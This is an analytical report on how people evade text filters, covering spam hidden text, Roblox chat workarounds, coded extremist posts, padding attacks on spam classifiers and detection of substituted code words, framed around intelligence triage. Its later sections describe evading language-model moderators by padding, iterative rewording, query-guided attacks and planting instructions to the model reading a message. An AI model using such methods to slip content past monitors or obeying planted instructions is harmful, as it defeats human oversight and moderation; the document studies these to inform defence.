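$$d=1-\frac{|F\cap R|}{|F\cup R|}$$

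$F$ is the set of distinct words the filter reads, and $R$ is the set the recipient sees. If the recipient sees 40 distinct words and the filter reads those 40 plus 10 hidden ones, the distance between $F$ and $R$ is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2.

Betts and colleagues sampled 1,483 emails from across the range of years, lengths and distances. They discarded 499 because of language or processing errors, examined the other 984 by hand, and found hidden content in 370. The average distance was 0.22 for emails with hidden content and 0.07 for those without, and recognition errors probably account for much of the distance in the second group.

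| What the sender hid | Emails | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of text | 214 | Padding |
| Characters inside words | 186 | Disrupting words that a filter might look for |
| Whole words inside sentences | 23 | Disrupting phrases that a filter might look for |

The rows add up to more than 370 because about 50 emails used more than one method. One email from 2007 contained the line "You have problems, we can solve it" and a link. Scraps of text about a programming book appeared below the link in white. A mortgage offer from 2004 had letters one pixel high inside the word "dear", so the greeting looked ordinary to the recipient, but a filter would process it as a string that is in no dictionary.

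The 370 emails are 38 per cent of the sample, but that is not the share of all spam with hidden text. Betts and colleagues chose the sample for variety and had already excluded all plain-text emails, which cannot hide text this way.

The 23 emails with inserted words all date from 2011 or earlier. Betts and colleagues suggest that spammers may have found the method less effective than the others, or too laborious, since choosing the right word to insert might require close knowledge of the filter. Both explanations are guesses. The archive shows what spammers sent, but not which of these emails would have got past a commercial filter, so measuring how much padding lowers a classifier's score requires experiments. Spammers did keep hiding passages and disrupting words for years, which suggests that they thought those methods were worth the trouble.

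A target of collection could also hide text in an email, but it would be more conspicuous there. A short personal note with 200 invisible words in it would be unusual, and software that compares the extracted text with the visible text would detect them. Betts and colleagues think that character recognition may take too much computation to filter mail as it arrives. It would be more practical for an agency to use it on the correspondence of a few known targets. Software that highlights words in the extracted text may also mark some that the recipient never saw, and an analyst who reads only that text would not know they were hidden.

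### Second attempts in Roblox chat

Chat preserves some failed attempts to get past a filter, whereas the spam archive contains only finished emails. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, checks messages before they appear and replaces blocked text with hash marks, so players can see at once when the filter has blocked something. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded 336 hours of chat on public servers for four popular games in 2024 and 2025. They used character recognition to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 of these messages, or about 4 per cent.

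To find unsafe messages that the filter had let through, they divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had a language model sort them. These are the categories it assigned:

| Category | Blocks flagged |
|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 |
| Grooming | 1,255 |
| Sexual content | 1,231 |
| Threats and violence | 923 |
| Hate speech | 273 |
| Self-harm | 192 |
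| Requests for personal information | 91 |
| Moving the conversation to another platform | 40 |

The counts are rough, and a block can appear in more than one row. The researchers checked 440 flagged cases themselves and confirmed 322. For sexual content, they confirmed only 39 of 80. In a separate test, the model missed about 29 per cent of the unsafe blocks. Kaushik and colleagues therefore use the counts to compare categories, and treat their findings as a lower bound on the amount of unsafe chat.

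Many of the grooming conversations contained no word that a filter would obviously block. In one, a player tells another "I want to see you", the second player describes where to find them and asks for an address, and the first later suggests meeting that day. Each line could come from a friend, and the danger is apparent only when the lines are read together. Naseer's cover story also became less believable over the series of emails. A system that scores one message at a time would miss both patterns.

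Kaushik and colleagues then read 12,612 messages to see how 94 users behaved after the filter had repeatedly masked their messages. Most often, these users spread a message over several lines. One asked another player for "a #", had a follow-up masked, and then sent "numbe" and "r" separately. Others reworded the message, misspelled it or swapped letters for digits and symbols. Some tried one variant after another to see what the filter would allow. A player who could not get the name of the chat service Discord past the filter eventually described it as an app that starts with "disco" and ends with "rd".

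Code words played only a small part. All those that Kaushik and colleagues observed were insults, and their examples are abbreviations such as "b", which other players can work out from context. None of the examples is an ordinary word with a prearranged meaning, like "wedding" in Zazi's emails. But the researchers could hardly have found such words, since they picked users with at least seven masked messages. Two players who had agreed on a code in advance and never triggered the filter would not have been among the 94.

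Researchers who started from harmful content instead of blocked messages found more substitution. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful teen videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai and identified 13 types of coded language. At least 11 per cent of the videos had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. The paper presents coded language as a way of evading moderation, which is probably often the intention. However, the researchers took all 1,755 videos from real teenagers' recommendation feeds, so the platforms had also let through the large majority in which nobody spotted a coded term.

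Users of platforms that ban particular terms seem to go through the same cycle as the Roblox players, but more slowly. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users who promote eating disorders invent new spellings to get round the bans. They also communicate through images and sound, which a text filter does not examine.

### Lawful users who expect suppression

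People who break no rules may also disguise their words if they believe software will penalise a subject the platform officially permits. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 British TikTok users who had posted videos. About 13 per cent said that TikTok had removed something they posted, and about 14 per cent thought it had suppressed something by leaving a video up but showing it to few people.

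In a survey by Ungless and colleagues, respondents believed on average that TikTok's algorithm censored several kinds of content that they thought its published rules allowed, or that they were unsure the rules allowed. These included political content, swearing, sex education, and posts about social justice or the experience of belonging to a minority. A sex educator who believes this has a good reason to misspell "sex", whether or not the belief is true. Ungless and colleagues did not report how many respondents altered their spelling, so the survey is evidence of a motive but does not measure how common the practice is.

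The respondents' beliefs often did not match their own experience. Although no nonbinary respondents reported losing a post about social justice, they were more convinced than men that TikTok censored such posts. TikTok usually gives a reason when it removes a video, but users have to infer suppression from low view counts, and a video may get few views because it is dull. Some users try different wordings to discover what the app blocks, while others pick up theories from people they follow. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that the survey referred to "censorship" throughout, which may have encouraged complaints.

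People often have lawful reasons to disguise words, so disguise alone is weak evidence of guilt. A detector for altered spellings would flag some extremists, along with sex educators and teenagers who want to swear. An agency that searched social media this way would need other evidence, such as the identity of the correspondent, before it could infer much from an odd spelling.

### Islamic State supporters on Facebook and elsewhere

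Supporters of the Islamic State risk losing their accounts as well as views. Ayad (2026) analysed 500 accounts, channels and websites over a month from December 2025 for *Coordinating Through Chaos*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. He concluded that supporters were using the same tactics as before and that these still worked. Some blurred the group's logo in videos, and others posted in Kurdish, which platforms moderate less closely than Arabic or English.

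Islamic State supporters also alter their text. The Combating Terrorism Center's 2025 article *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* describes "broken text", in which they put punctuation, spaces or symbols between the letters of words such as "jihad". Sometimes they write only the beginning of a word and complete it with an emoji. According to the article, this "appear[s] to be confusing automated systems", but the platforms have not revealed why they missed particular posts.

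One unofficial news outlet used 43 emojis as a code for kinds of attack, enemies and messages. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reported a 42-emoji version and said that the outlets gave followers a key. Ayad found a list of 47 emojis. Publishing a key weakens the code because a moderator can join the channel and read the key. The outlets accept this risk because they want to reach thousands of strangers. Naseer and Sohaib did not face it, since only a few people needed to understand their emails.

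Other supporters barely hide. McCafferty (2026), in *Forgetting the basics?*, identified 158 prolific pro-Islamic State accounts on Facebook in January 2026. They posted official videos and newsletters under the group's own branding, with well-known slogans and hashtags, and all 158 were still active in March. McCafferty attributes this to a decline in moderation. From 2016, sustained enforcement by the large platforms drove the group to Telegram and then to smaller services, and he argues that the same methods would work again if companies applied them.

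His observation that undisguised propaganda can stay on Facebook for two months makes it harder to credit disguises for a post's survival. A post in broken text might have stayed up without the disguise. Ayad also says it is unclear whether some accounts are receiving more views because of weaker moderation, the way the platforms work or something the supporters have changed.

The two samples also depend on how easy the accounts were to find. Ayad's team located Facebook accounts with simple keyword searches and then followed their connections to others. Supporters who disguised every keyword and avoided the main network would have been much less likely to appear in the results.

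Enforcement seems to have changed where these supporters post more than how they write. GNET (2023) reported that their efforts to evade moderation on Facebook and Instagram had changed little, and Ayad said much the same three years later. Simple tactics may be good enough, or platforms may have put too little pressure on supporters to make them invent better ones.

Coded language in the drug trade is even harder to interpret. Researchers analysed 23 million transactions on Venmo, an American payment app, and found at least 83,068 users whose payment notes contained drug-related words, slang or emojis, according to UC Davis. That is about 4 per cent of the two million users in the data. According to a statement quoted by 9to5Mac (2022), sellers on social media choose such terms to evade both the police and the platforms' algorithms. Some surely do, but people also use slang with friends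 when no one is filtering it, and some of the Venmo notes may be jokes, so we cannot tell from the figure how many users were trying to avoid detection.

### Why these studies give no success rates

As with al-Qaeda's codes, nobody can tell from these observations how often a disguise succeeds. Observers see some of the messages that get past a filter, but they may miss others because the disguise deceives them too. Software is not yet a reliable remedy. De Kock, Talat and Madhyastha (2025) found in *IYKYK* that general-purpose language models could not consistently decode extremists' in-group language.

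Observers see even less of what a platform has stopped. On Roblox, the hash marks show that the filter blocked something but not what it was. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) points out that an outsider cannot tell whether TikTok or the user took down a missing video.

Missing removal counts could completely change the conclusion about how often evasion succeeds. Researchers who find 100 disguised posts on a platform cannot tell from those posts how many others it removed. If those 100 are the only ones that got through and the platform removed another 100, half of all attempts succeeded. If it removed 9,900, only 1 per cent did.

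### Who finds out whether a message got through

Spammers don't need a researcher to tell them their success rate, because they can first test an email on their own inboxes, as Betts and colleagues note. Other senders know less about what happened to their messages:

| Sender | What the sender can see | What the sender has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Whether a test email reached an inbox | Which feature of the email made the difference |
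| Roblox player | Which part of a message the filter masked | The rule behind the masking |
| TikTok user | Removals, usually with a reason | Whether low views mean suppression |
| Islamic State supporter | Whether a post or account is still up | Whether software, a moderator or another user's report led to a removal |
| Target of collection | Usually nothing | Whether anyone selected or read the message |

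A target of collection cannot assume that a code has worked because nothing has happened to him. MI5 officers followed Naseer for weeks before his arrest, and during that time he might not have been able to tell whether his code had worked or he was being watched. Even after an arrest, a target's associates can draw the wrong conclusion about what gave him away. Investigators found Zazi through his handler's email account, so associates who responded by replacing the word "marriage" would have changed something that had not exposed him. Targets are therefore in much the same position as TikTok users who suspect that their posts are being suppressed, except that targets have no view counts to check.

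Targets of collection also have more to lose from a single failure than spammers do. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of a spammer's million emails, the spammer still reaches 10,000 people. If a target sends 30 messages and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of selection, the chance that an analyst receives at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a disguise good enough for spam may be useless to someone who needs every message to go unnoticed.

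Spammers and targets of collection also write for different readers. Strangers have to understand spam at a glance, so spammers prefer disguises that readers overlook, such as tiny letters inside a word. A target usually writes to someone he knows and can agree on a code with beforehand. Studies of civilian filters are therefore likely to find many altered spellings and very few private codes, but this should not be taken as evidence that targets favour altered spellings.

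Targets could borrow techniques that spammers have refined against commercial filters. Whether these would work against an agency depends on how closely its software resembles those filters.

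## Experiments on padding text to defeat a classifier

To measure how well padding works, researchers need their own filter, so they can pad messages it blocks and count how many it then lets through. The most detailed experiments of this kind date from 2004 to 2008 and tested the spam filters of that time. There is less work on language models, and part of it concerns a related problem, in which a model fails to detect a short passage in a long document.

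### Two filters trained on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in early May 2004. Each filter had almost 290,000 features, including words and details of the message headers.

They set each cutoff so that the filter wrongly blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail. This is a high rate, which they attributed partly to users mislabelling their mail. When they briefly tried 5 per cent, the filters were easier to defeat, as one would expect. Blocking less legitimate mail requires a higher cutoff, so a spam message's score doesn't have to fall as far to get below it. Triage has to run at a far lower false positive rate than either, so it may be more exposed to padding than these filters were.

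Lowd and Meek then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the cutoff. On this scale, any set of added words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words have an average weight of $\bar w$, the number needed is

$$n=\frac{1}{|\bar w|}$$

The average negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.0243, which gives about 41 words. For maximum entropy it is about 44. The two filters look alike on this measure, but their extremes were very different:

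| Weight | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative | −0.1329 | −0.6346 |
| Average negative | −0.0243 | −0.0229 |
| Average positive | 0.0449 | 0.0199 |
| Most positive | 0.1302 | 0.5398 |

Adding two words as strong as the most negative word in the maximum entropy filter would be enough to release the median message. With naive Bayes, it would take eight.

The maximum entropy filter was also more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31 per cent less spam at the same false positive rate. Its accuracy and its vulnerability to padding probably have the same cause. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, whereas maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together and can give a very large one to a word that settles otherwise doubtful messages. Maximum entropy also divides weight between words that usually occur together, such as "meeting" and "agenda". Naive Bayes counts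 both in full, which spreads its scores over a wider range, so any single word covers less of the distance to the cutoff.

Lowd and Meek made the maximum entropy filter's weights less extreme by training it with a stricter penalty on large ones. Attackers who could test words on the filter then needed 60 to 100 per cent more words to defeat it, though it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. An even stricter penalty might have helped more, but would have made the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

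### Guessing which words look innocent

The figure of 41 words applies to a sender who can pick out words with negative weights. Lowd and Meek first looked at senders who have no access to the filter and have to guess.

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Their average weight was positive, so 132 of them would raise a message's score a further unit above the naive Bayes cutoff. Spammers had already been adding random words, and such words had become more typical of spam than of legitimate messages. Common English words lowered the score, but the sender needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words.

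The best guesses came from a frequency ratio. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more often they occurred in ordinary English than in a public collection of spam. They then calculated from the filters' weights how many of the top-ranked words would release the median blocked message:

| Source of ordinary English | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news from 1987 | 112 | 735 |
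| Written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions from 1992 | 257 | 149 |

The best results, 112 and 149 words, came from different sources, and the source that worked best against each filter worked worst against the other. A sender using Reuters news against the maximum entropy filter would have needed 735 words. Someone guessing without feedback would not know which filter they faced, so the best figure in each column understates how hard guessing is.

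Calculating the frequency ratio requires plenty of spam, which is easy to find. To mislead triage in the same way, a target of collection would need a large sample of the messages that an agency wants, but they have only their own correspondence to go by. Padding on this scale is also awkward in a private message. Adding 112 words to "The parcel is with Marta tonight" would make it about 20 times as long.

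How well guessing works also depends on the filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made thousands of versions of one very short advertisement for anti-spyware software, adding between 10 and 400 random words to each. They ran these through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on public collections of mail.

With 100 common English words added to the advertisement, SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 200 words added, it classified all of them as legitimate. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, since 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed as legitimate. CRM114 caught every version, and common words mostly pushed its scores further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggest that some of the added words may have formed sequences that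 CRM114 treated as signs of spam.

The researchers trained CRM114 only on messages it got wrong, as its documentation recommended, and SpamBayes on everything. The difference in training could therefore account for some of the difference in results. They also used only one advertisement, and acknowledged that a larger test was needed.

Random dictionary words also worked on SpamBayes, although less well than common words. With 200 dictionary words added, 269 of the 1,000 versions passed as legitimate. This conflicts with the Hotmail result, but the weight a filter gives a random word depends on its training data, and a word starts to count as evidence of spam once enough spammers have used it.

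### Learning from the filter's verdicts

A sender who can submit test messages has much less to guess. Lowd and Meek simulated this by finding a message so close to the cutoff that one word decided the verdict. Adding another word to it then showed whether that word counted as innocent. One version of the search stopped at the first usable words, and a longer one looked for the strongest. This is how many words each needed to release the median blocked message, with the average number of test messages in brackets:

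| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no tests | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First usable words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was somewhat harder to defeat than the other filter when the sender could only guess, but much easier once the sender could test it and find its extreme weights.

Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails past a filter. If the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many. A target of collection who wants to send 30 messages has far less use for such testing, and in any case never sees the classifier's results, which the testing depends on.

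In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many tests a sender needs in principle. They considered linear classifiers, which flag a message $x$ if the weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot x$, exceeds a threshold $T$. The sender has an ideal message $x^a$ and wants the cheapest altered version that gets through:

$$\min_x\ \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i-x_i^a\rvert\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x\le T$$

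Here $a_i$ is the penalty for changing feature $i$. If every penalty is 1, the sum is the number of words added or removed. The sender starts with one message that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can test any other message on the classifier.

When features can take any value, the sender can estimate every weight by changing one feature at a time until the verdict flips. They can then get as close as they like to the message that evades the classifier with the least change. The number of tests this takes is manageable because it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Words are harder because they are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even working out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

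But the sender does not need to know all the weights. Suppose they have found an altered message that passes, but another version would pass with fewer than half as many changes. Then some change in the shorter solution must move the classifier's score further toward passing than two of the changes in the longer one combined. A search that keeps trying to replace two changes with one will find that replacement, so it cannot stop until the number of changes is at most twice the minimum.

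On the Hotmail filters, the search did better than this guarantee. The median solution changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy, and no solution changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. The search took a median of 261,000 tests for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 common words instead of a dictionary of 23,000, the median number of tests fell to about 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of runs for naive Bayes and 28 per cent for maximum entropy in which the search never started.

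Lowd writes on his website that later work with Stevens (2013) showed that some non-linear classifiers, built by combining linear ones, can be vulnerable to similar attacks. The 2005 paper left open what a sender could learn from passive observation when test queries are impractical. Most targets of collection cannot even observe the classifier's decisions, unless they can obtain the classifier that the agency uses.

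### Filters that expect padding

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and named counter-terrorism among the fields where it might apply. The adversary pays for each change to a message and gains something if the message gets through, so they make the cheapest set of changes that will work, or none if it would cost more than it is worth. The classifier then takes this behaviour into account. If $A(x)$ is what the adversary would turn an original message $x$ into, the probability that a malicious message arrives in the form $x'$ is

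$$P_A(x'\mid\text{malicious})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{malicious})$$

The sum covers every original message that the adversary would have disguised as $x'$. The new filter treats a message as suspicious if it only just passes the old filter and would look like typical spam without the few words in it that strongly indicate legitimate mail.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and let the adversary add up to 20 words to each spam message. In the setting where blocking a legitimate message cost ten times as much as missing spam, the errors were as follows:

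| Filter and mail | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes, padded spam | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, padded spam | 93 | 0 |

Padding completely defeated the ordinary filter but had no overall effect on the adversary-aware one. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. It got 408 of the 481 messages past the ordinary filter and 164 past the adversary-aware one.

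These results depend on the adversary knowing every weight in the ordinary filter, and on the new filter's designers knowing the penalty the adversary incurs for each change. The new filter is also designed for an adversary who always chooses the best changes. A target of collection has no such knowledge of an agency's software, and an agency would have to guess how its targets pad their messages. Dalvi and colleagues did not test a sender who adds the wrong words and so might not fit the new filter's assumptions.

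The game also ran for several rounds without stabilizing. Once the adversary had used a set of innocent words heavily, the retrained filter no longer gave them negative weights, so the adversary switched to others. The abandoned words then became rare in spam, regained their negative weights and were worth using again.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, padding spam with the strongest words made the naive Bayes filter block 87 per cent less of it and the maximum entropy filter more than 99 per cent less. They then padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data and retrained both filters. On another 5,000 messages, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had ordinary spam before the attack.

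The test conditions favoured the defender. Lowd and Meek duplicated the new examples to give them extra weight, and chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data. The attacker also didn't look for new words after the filter changed.

An agency would find retraining harder than a mail service does. Recipients see the spam that gets through and can report it, but usually nobody reads a padded message that falls below an agency's cutoff, so nobody can label it as a mistake. The agency would have to sample rejected messages, and if only a few per million are worth reading, the sample would have to be very large to contain many padded ones. Retraining on intercepted text is also risky because the senders write the training examples and could write them to mislead the classifier.

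Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, looked for a defence that would work without padded examples. Their filter divides an email into parts and treats it as spam if at least one part is spam. If $p_j$ is the probability that part $j$ is spam, then

$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

If the original text of a padded message has a probability of 0.9 and the padding has 0.01, the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.90, so the padding makes almost no difference. A filter that added the log-odds of the two parts would give about 0.08 and let the message through.

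Jorgensen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing emails, using 36,674 messages from a public collection. The most successful sorted the words into three groups according to whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neither. The researchers then added up to 500 innocent words to half of the spam messages. They measured recall, the share of spam that a filter catches, with the cutoff set so that 90 per cent of what it flagged was spam:

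| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Parts divided by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Parts divided at the middle of the email | 0.972 | 0.673 |

The recall figures understate the effect of padding, because half of the spam had none. If ordinary logistic regression still caught nearly all of the unpadded spam, it must have caught only about 15 per cent of the padded spam. By the same calculation, the filter that grouped words by type caught about 89 per cent of the padded spam.

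Cutting emails at the middle worked less well because a large enough block of padding extends into both halves. Scattering the innocent words through the message instead of putting them at the end reduced recall to 0.506. Sorting words by type does not depend on their position, so scattering made no difference to it.

A simpler defence would be to ignore innocent words. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried this, and padding then had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757 even on ordinary mail. Innocent words are useful evidence when nobody is manipulating them, and a filter that ignores them loses that evidence on every message.

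In the most extreme test, the attacker knew the training data and the filter's 500 features, and added every innocent word among them to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.743 for the filter that grouped words by type and to 0.057 for ordinary logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. A target of collection could not mount that attack without inside information. The ordinary attack needed no verdicts from the filter, but it required a labelled collection of spam and legitimate mail from which to choose the words.

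Jorgensen and colleagues also confirmed that retraining helps. After they added 30 innocent words to half of the spam in the training data, padding made spam easier to detect. This works only while senders keep using the same words, as they did in this experiment.

### Language models and long documents

A transformer does not classify text by adding up word weights, but padding could still work because a fine-tuned transformer also learns which kinds of text are usually innocent. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, a small predecessor of today's chatbots, on three collections of spam. They chose innocent words by attacking a simpler classifier they had trained themselves, then added those words to spam at various positions, both as loose words and in sentences made from them. They report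 that both models were susceptible.

This attack doesn't require any classifications from the model under attack, so it is more relevant to targets of collection than most of the spam experiments. But it requires labelled examples that resemble the model's training data, and an agency's data may look nothing like public spam.

Tang and Li also weakened the test by cutting every message to 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few sentences added at the start of an email could therefore push the spam out of the model's input, and anything added at the end of a long email would never reach the model. The model may have missed some spam because it received little of it, not because innocent words outweighed it. The result is a useful warning about systems that read only the beginning of a document, but weak evidence about models that read all of it. Both models were also several years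 old by 2025.

Other attacks on newer classifiers do more than add harmless text. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that leading commercial language models often missed harmful posts that software had repeatedly reworded in response to the models' verdicts. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who can query a classifier can use word rankings like those LIME produces to help evade it. A sender can also include instructions to the language model reading the message. The sender can try this without feedback, but then cannot tell whether it worked.

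Padding can mislead some classifiers by its length alone, even if the added text is not especially innocent. Adding a thousand neutral words doesn't change the score in a filter that sums word weights, but a language model may overlook a short passage in a long document. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a long report about something else contains one relevant paragraph.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media, into numbered lists of between 600 and 6,000 tokens and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They repeated each combination of settings 128 times with different sentences.

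The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew longer. They did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and worse when harmful sentences were very rare or very common. They generally detected harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning of a list. They also recognised explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse, which a cover story about a wedding more closely resembles.

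The experiment does not measure how often a model would fail to flag a harmful document. A system that flags a document when it finds one harmful sentence can miss several others and still flag it. If harmful sentences make up 5 per cent of a 6,000-token list, there are about ten of them, and a model with a one-half probability of finding each would almost always find at least one. If there were only one harmful sentence, the model would miss the document half the time. Real documents are also more coherent than random lists of sentences, which could make an odd passage easier or harder to notice. The three models were also small by 2025 standards, so larger ones may do considerably better.

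One remedy is to split long documents and score each piece separately, much as Jorgensen and colleagues did with emails. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results show that this could produce many false alarms. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 caught 98 per cent of the toxic comments in one collection, but only 28 per cent of the comments it flagged were toxic. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the harmless comments. If errors were independent, a harmless document of ten such sentences would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Qwen 2.5, the most accurate of the three models, wrongly flagged about 13 per cent, which would make the chance 74 per cent.

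Scoring sentences one at a time also misses meaning that only appears when they are read together, as in the Roblox conversations that looked harmless line by line. Somewhat larger chunks may be a reasonable compromise. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, Llama 3 was sometimes more precise on lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens than on single sentences, though it also missed more of the harmful sentences. An agency that split documents this way would have to find the right chunk size by testing its own model on its own material, with relevant passages of known length placed at different points.

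## Experiments on detecting substituted words

Unlike padding, a code word removes the revealing word from a message, so software cannot match it. Software may still detect that the substitute does not fit the sentence, and it needs no list of codes to do so. Most researchers who have tried this approach made their test material by swapping words in ordinary sentences. This let them count errors exactly, but their substitutions were cruder than those people choose for themselves.

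### Rare words that recur across messages

Skillicorn (2005) argued in *Beyond Keyword Filtering for Message and Conversation Detection* that avoiding the words on a watchlist creates a detectable pattern. Suppose a group agrees to write "orchard" instead of "warehouse". One message about an orchard is unremarkable, but if the group often discusses its warehouse, "orchard" will recur in its messages, probably alongside other odd substitutes.

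Skillicorn's slides *Detecting Related Message Traffic* show how software could find this pattern. He generated an artificial table with roughly 1,000 rows for messages and 400 columns for nouns, in which each cell held the number of times a noun appeared in a message. As in real English, a few nouns were very common and most were rare. He then added ten messages from an imaginary threat group, each with a random selection from the same six rare nouns. The software splits the table $A$ into two smaller ones:

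$$A\approx CF$$

Each row of $F$ is a pattern of word use, and each row of $C$ records how strongly one message shows each pattern. In singular value decomposition, one of the two techniques he tried, the first pattern accounts for as much of the variation between messages as possible, and each later pattern accounts for as much as possible of what remains. With three patterns, each message is a point in three-dimensional space. The ten planted messages lay apart from the others.

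This calculation does not use addresses or telephone numbers, so it could connect messages from people who keep changing accounts. Investigators found Zazi through his handler's account and did not need the calculation, but a more careful group might not leave such a lead.

Skillicorn also planted ten messages that shared common nouns, and then ten that used rare nouns independently. Neither set stood out. This doesn't support his conclusion that conversations about unusual subjects would not cause false alarms, because people who discuss an unusual subject share its vocabulary. Emails about a real wedding repeat "florist" and "caterer" much as the planted messages repeated their six nouns, so the software might well pick them out too.

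A group can weaken this signature by choosing substitutes about as common as the words they replace. Fong, Skillicorn and colleagues tried to detect such substitutions.

### "The campaign will happen tonight"

Their worked example was the sentence "we expect that the attack will happen tonight". "Campaign" is about as common in English as "attack", so it served as the substitute. To find out how well each word fitted, they counted the web pages that the Yahoo search engine returned for various combinations of words. Their simplest measure was sentence oddity:

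$$\text{sentence oddity}=\frac{\text{pages containing the other words}}{\text{pages containing all the words}}$$

Removing a word from a search should raise the number of pages found a lot if the word doesn't fit the sentence but only a little if it does, since a word that fits often appears with its neighbours. A Yahoo search returned 5.78 million pages with the other words of the sentence, 2.42 million with those words and "attack", and 1.63 million with those words and "campaign". Sentence oddity is the count without the word divided by the count with it, so it is 2.4 for the original sentence and 3.5 for the disguised version. An enhanced version of the measure excludes pages containing the suspect word from the numerator.

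Another measure counts the pages containing the exact phrase that runs from the suspect word rightward to the next content word, including any function words such as "will" in between. "Attack will happen" had 9,260 pages and "campaign will happen" only 132. The same count to the left gave 50 pages for "expect that the attack" and 77 for "expect that the campaign", although "attack" should have had the higher count.

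Fong and colleagues also replaced the suspect word with a more general one and recorded the change in the number of pages. For example, they replaced "attack" with "operation" and "campaign" with "race". Generalising a word that fits can make a sentence stranger, as when "feline" replaces "cat" in "The cat sat by the fire", but generalising a word that doesn't fit tends to make the sentence more ordinary.

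The last column of this table gives the cutoffs they derived from their training sentences:

| Measure | With "attack" | With "campaign" | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence oddity | 2.4 | 3.5 | above 4.6 |
| Enhanced sentence oddity | 1.4 | 2.5 | above 0.98 |
| Phrase count to the left | 50 | 77 | below 155 |
| Phrase count to the right | 9,260 | 132 | below 612 |
| Change with a more general word | −1.11 million | +0.34 million | above −6 |

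Sentence oddity rises with the substitution, as expected, but alone it would flag neither sentence. Enhanced oddity and the left-hand phrase count would flag both, including the one with no substitution. Only the last two measures in the table distinguish the two sentences.

### Results on office emails and news

For the main experiment, Fong and colleagues took 1,714 sentences of 5 to 15 words from the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. They took another 566 from the Brown corpus, a collection of more formal American prose from 1961. They then made a disguised copy of each sentence by replacing its first noun with the next most frequent noun on a standard list. A quarter of the material served as the test set:

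| Detector | Enron: detected | Enron: false positives | Brown: detected | Brown: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence oddity alone | 51% | 21% | 30% | 15% |
| Phrase count to the right alone | 84% | 52% | 27% | 9% |
| Enhanced sentence oddity alone | 72% | 23% | 59% | 17% |
| Decision tree using all measures | 95% | 11% | 84% | 16% |

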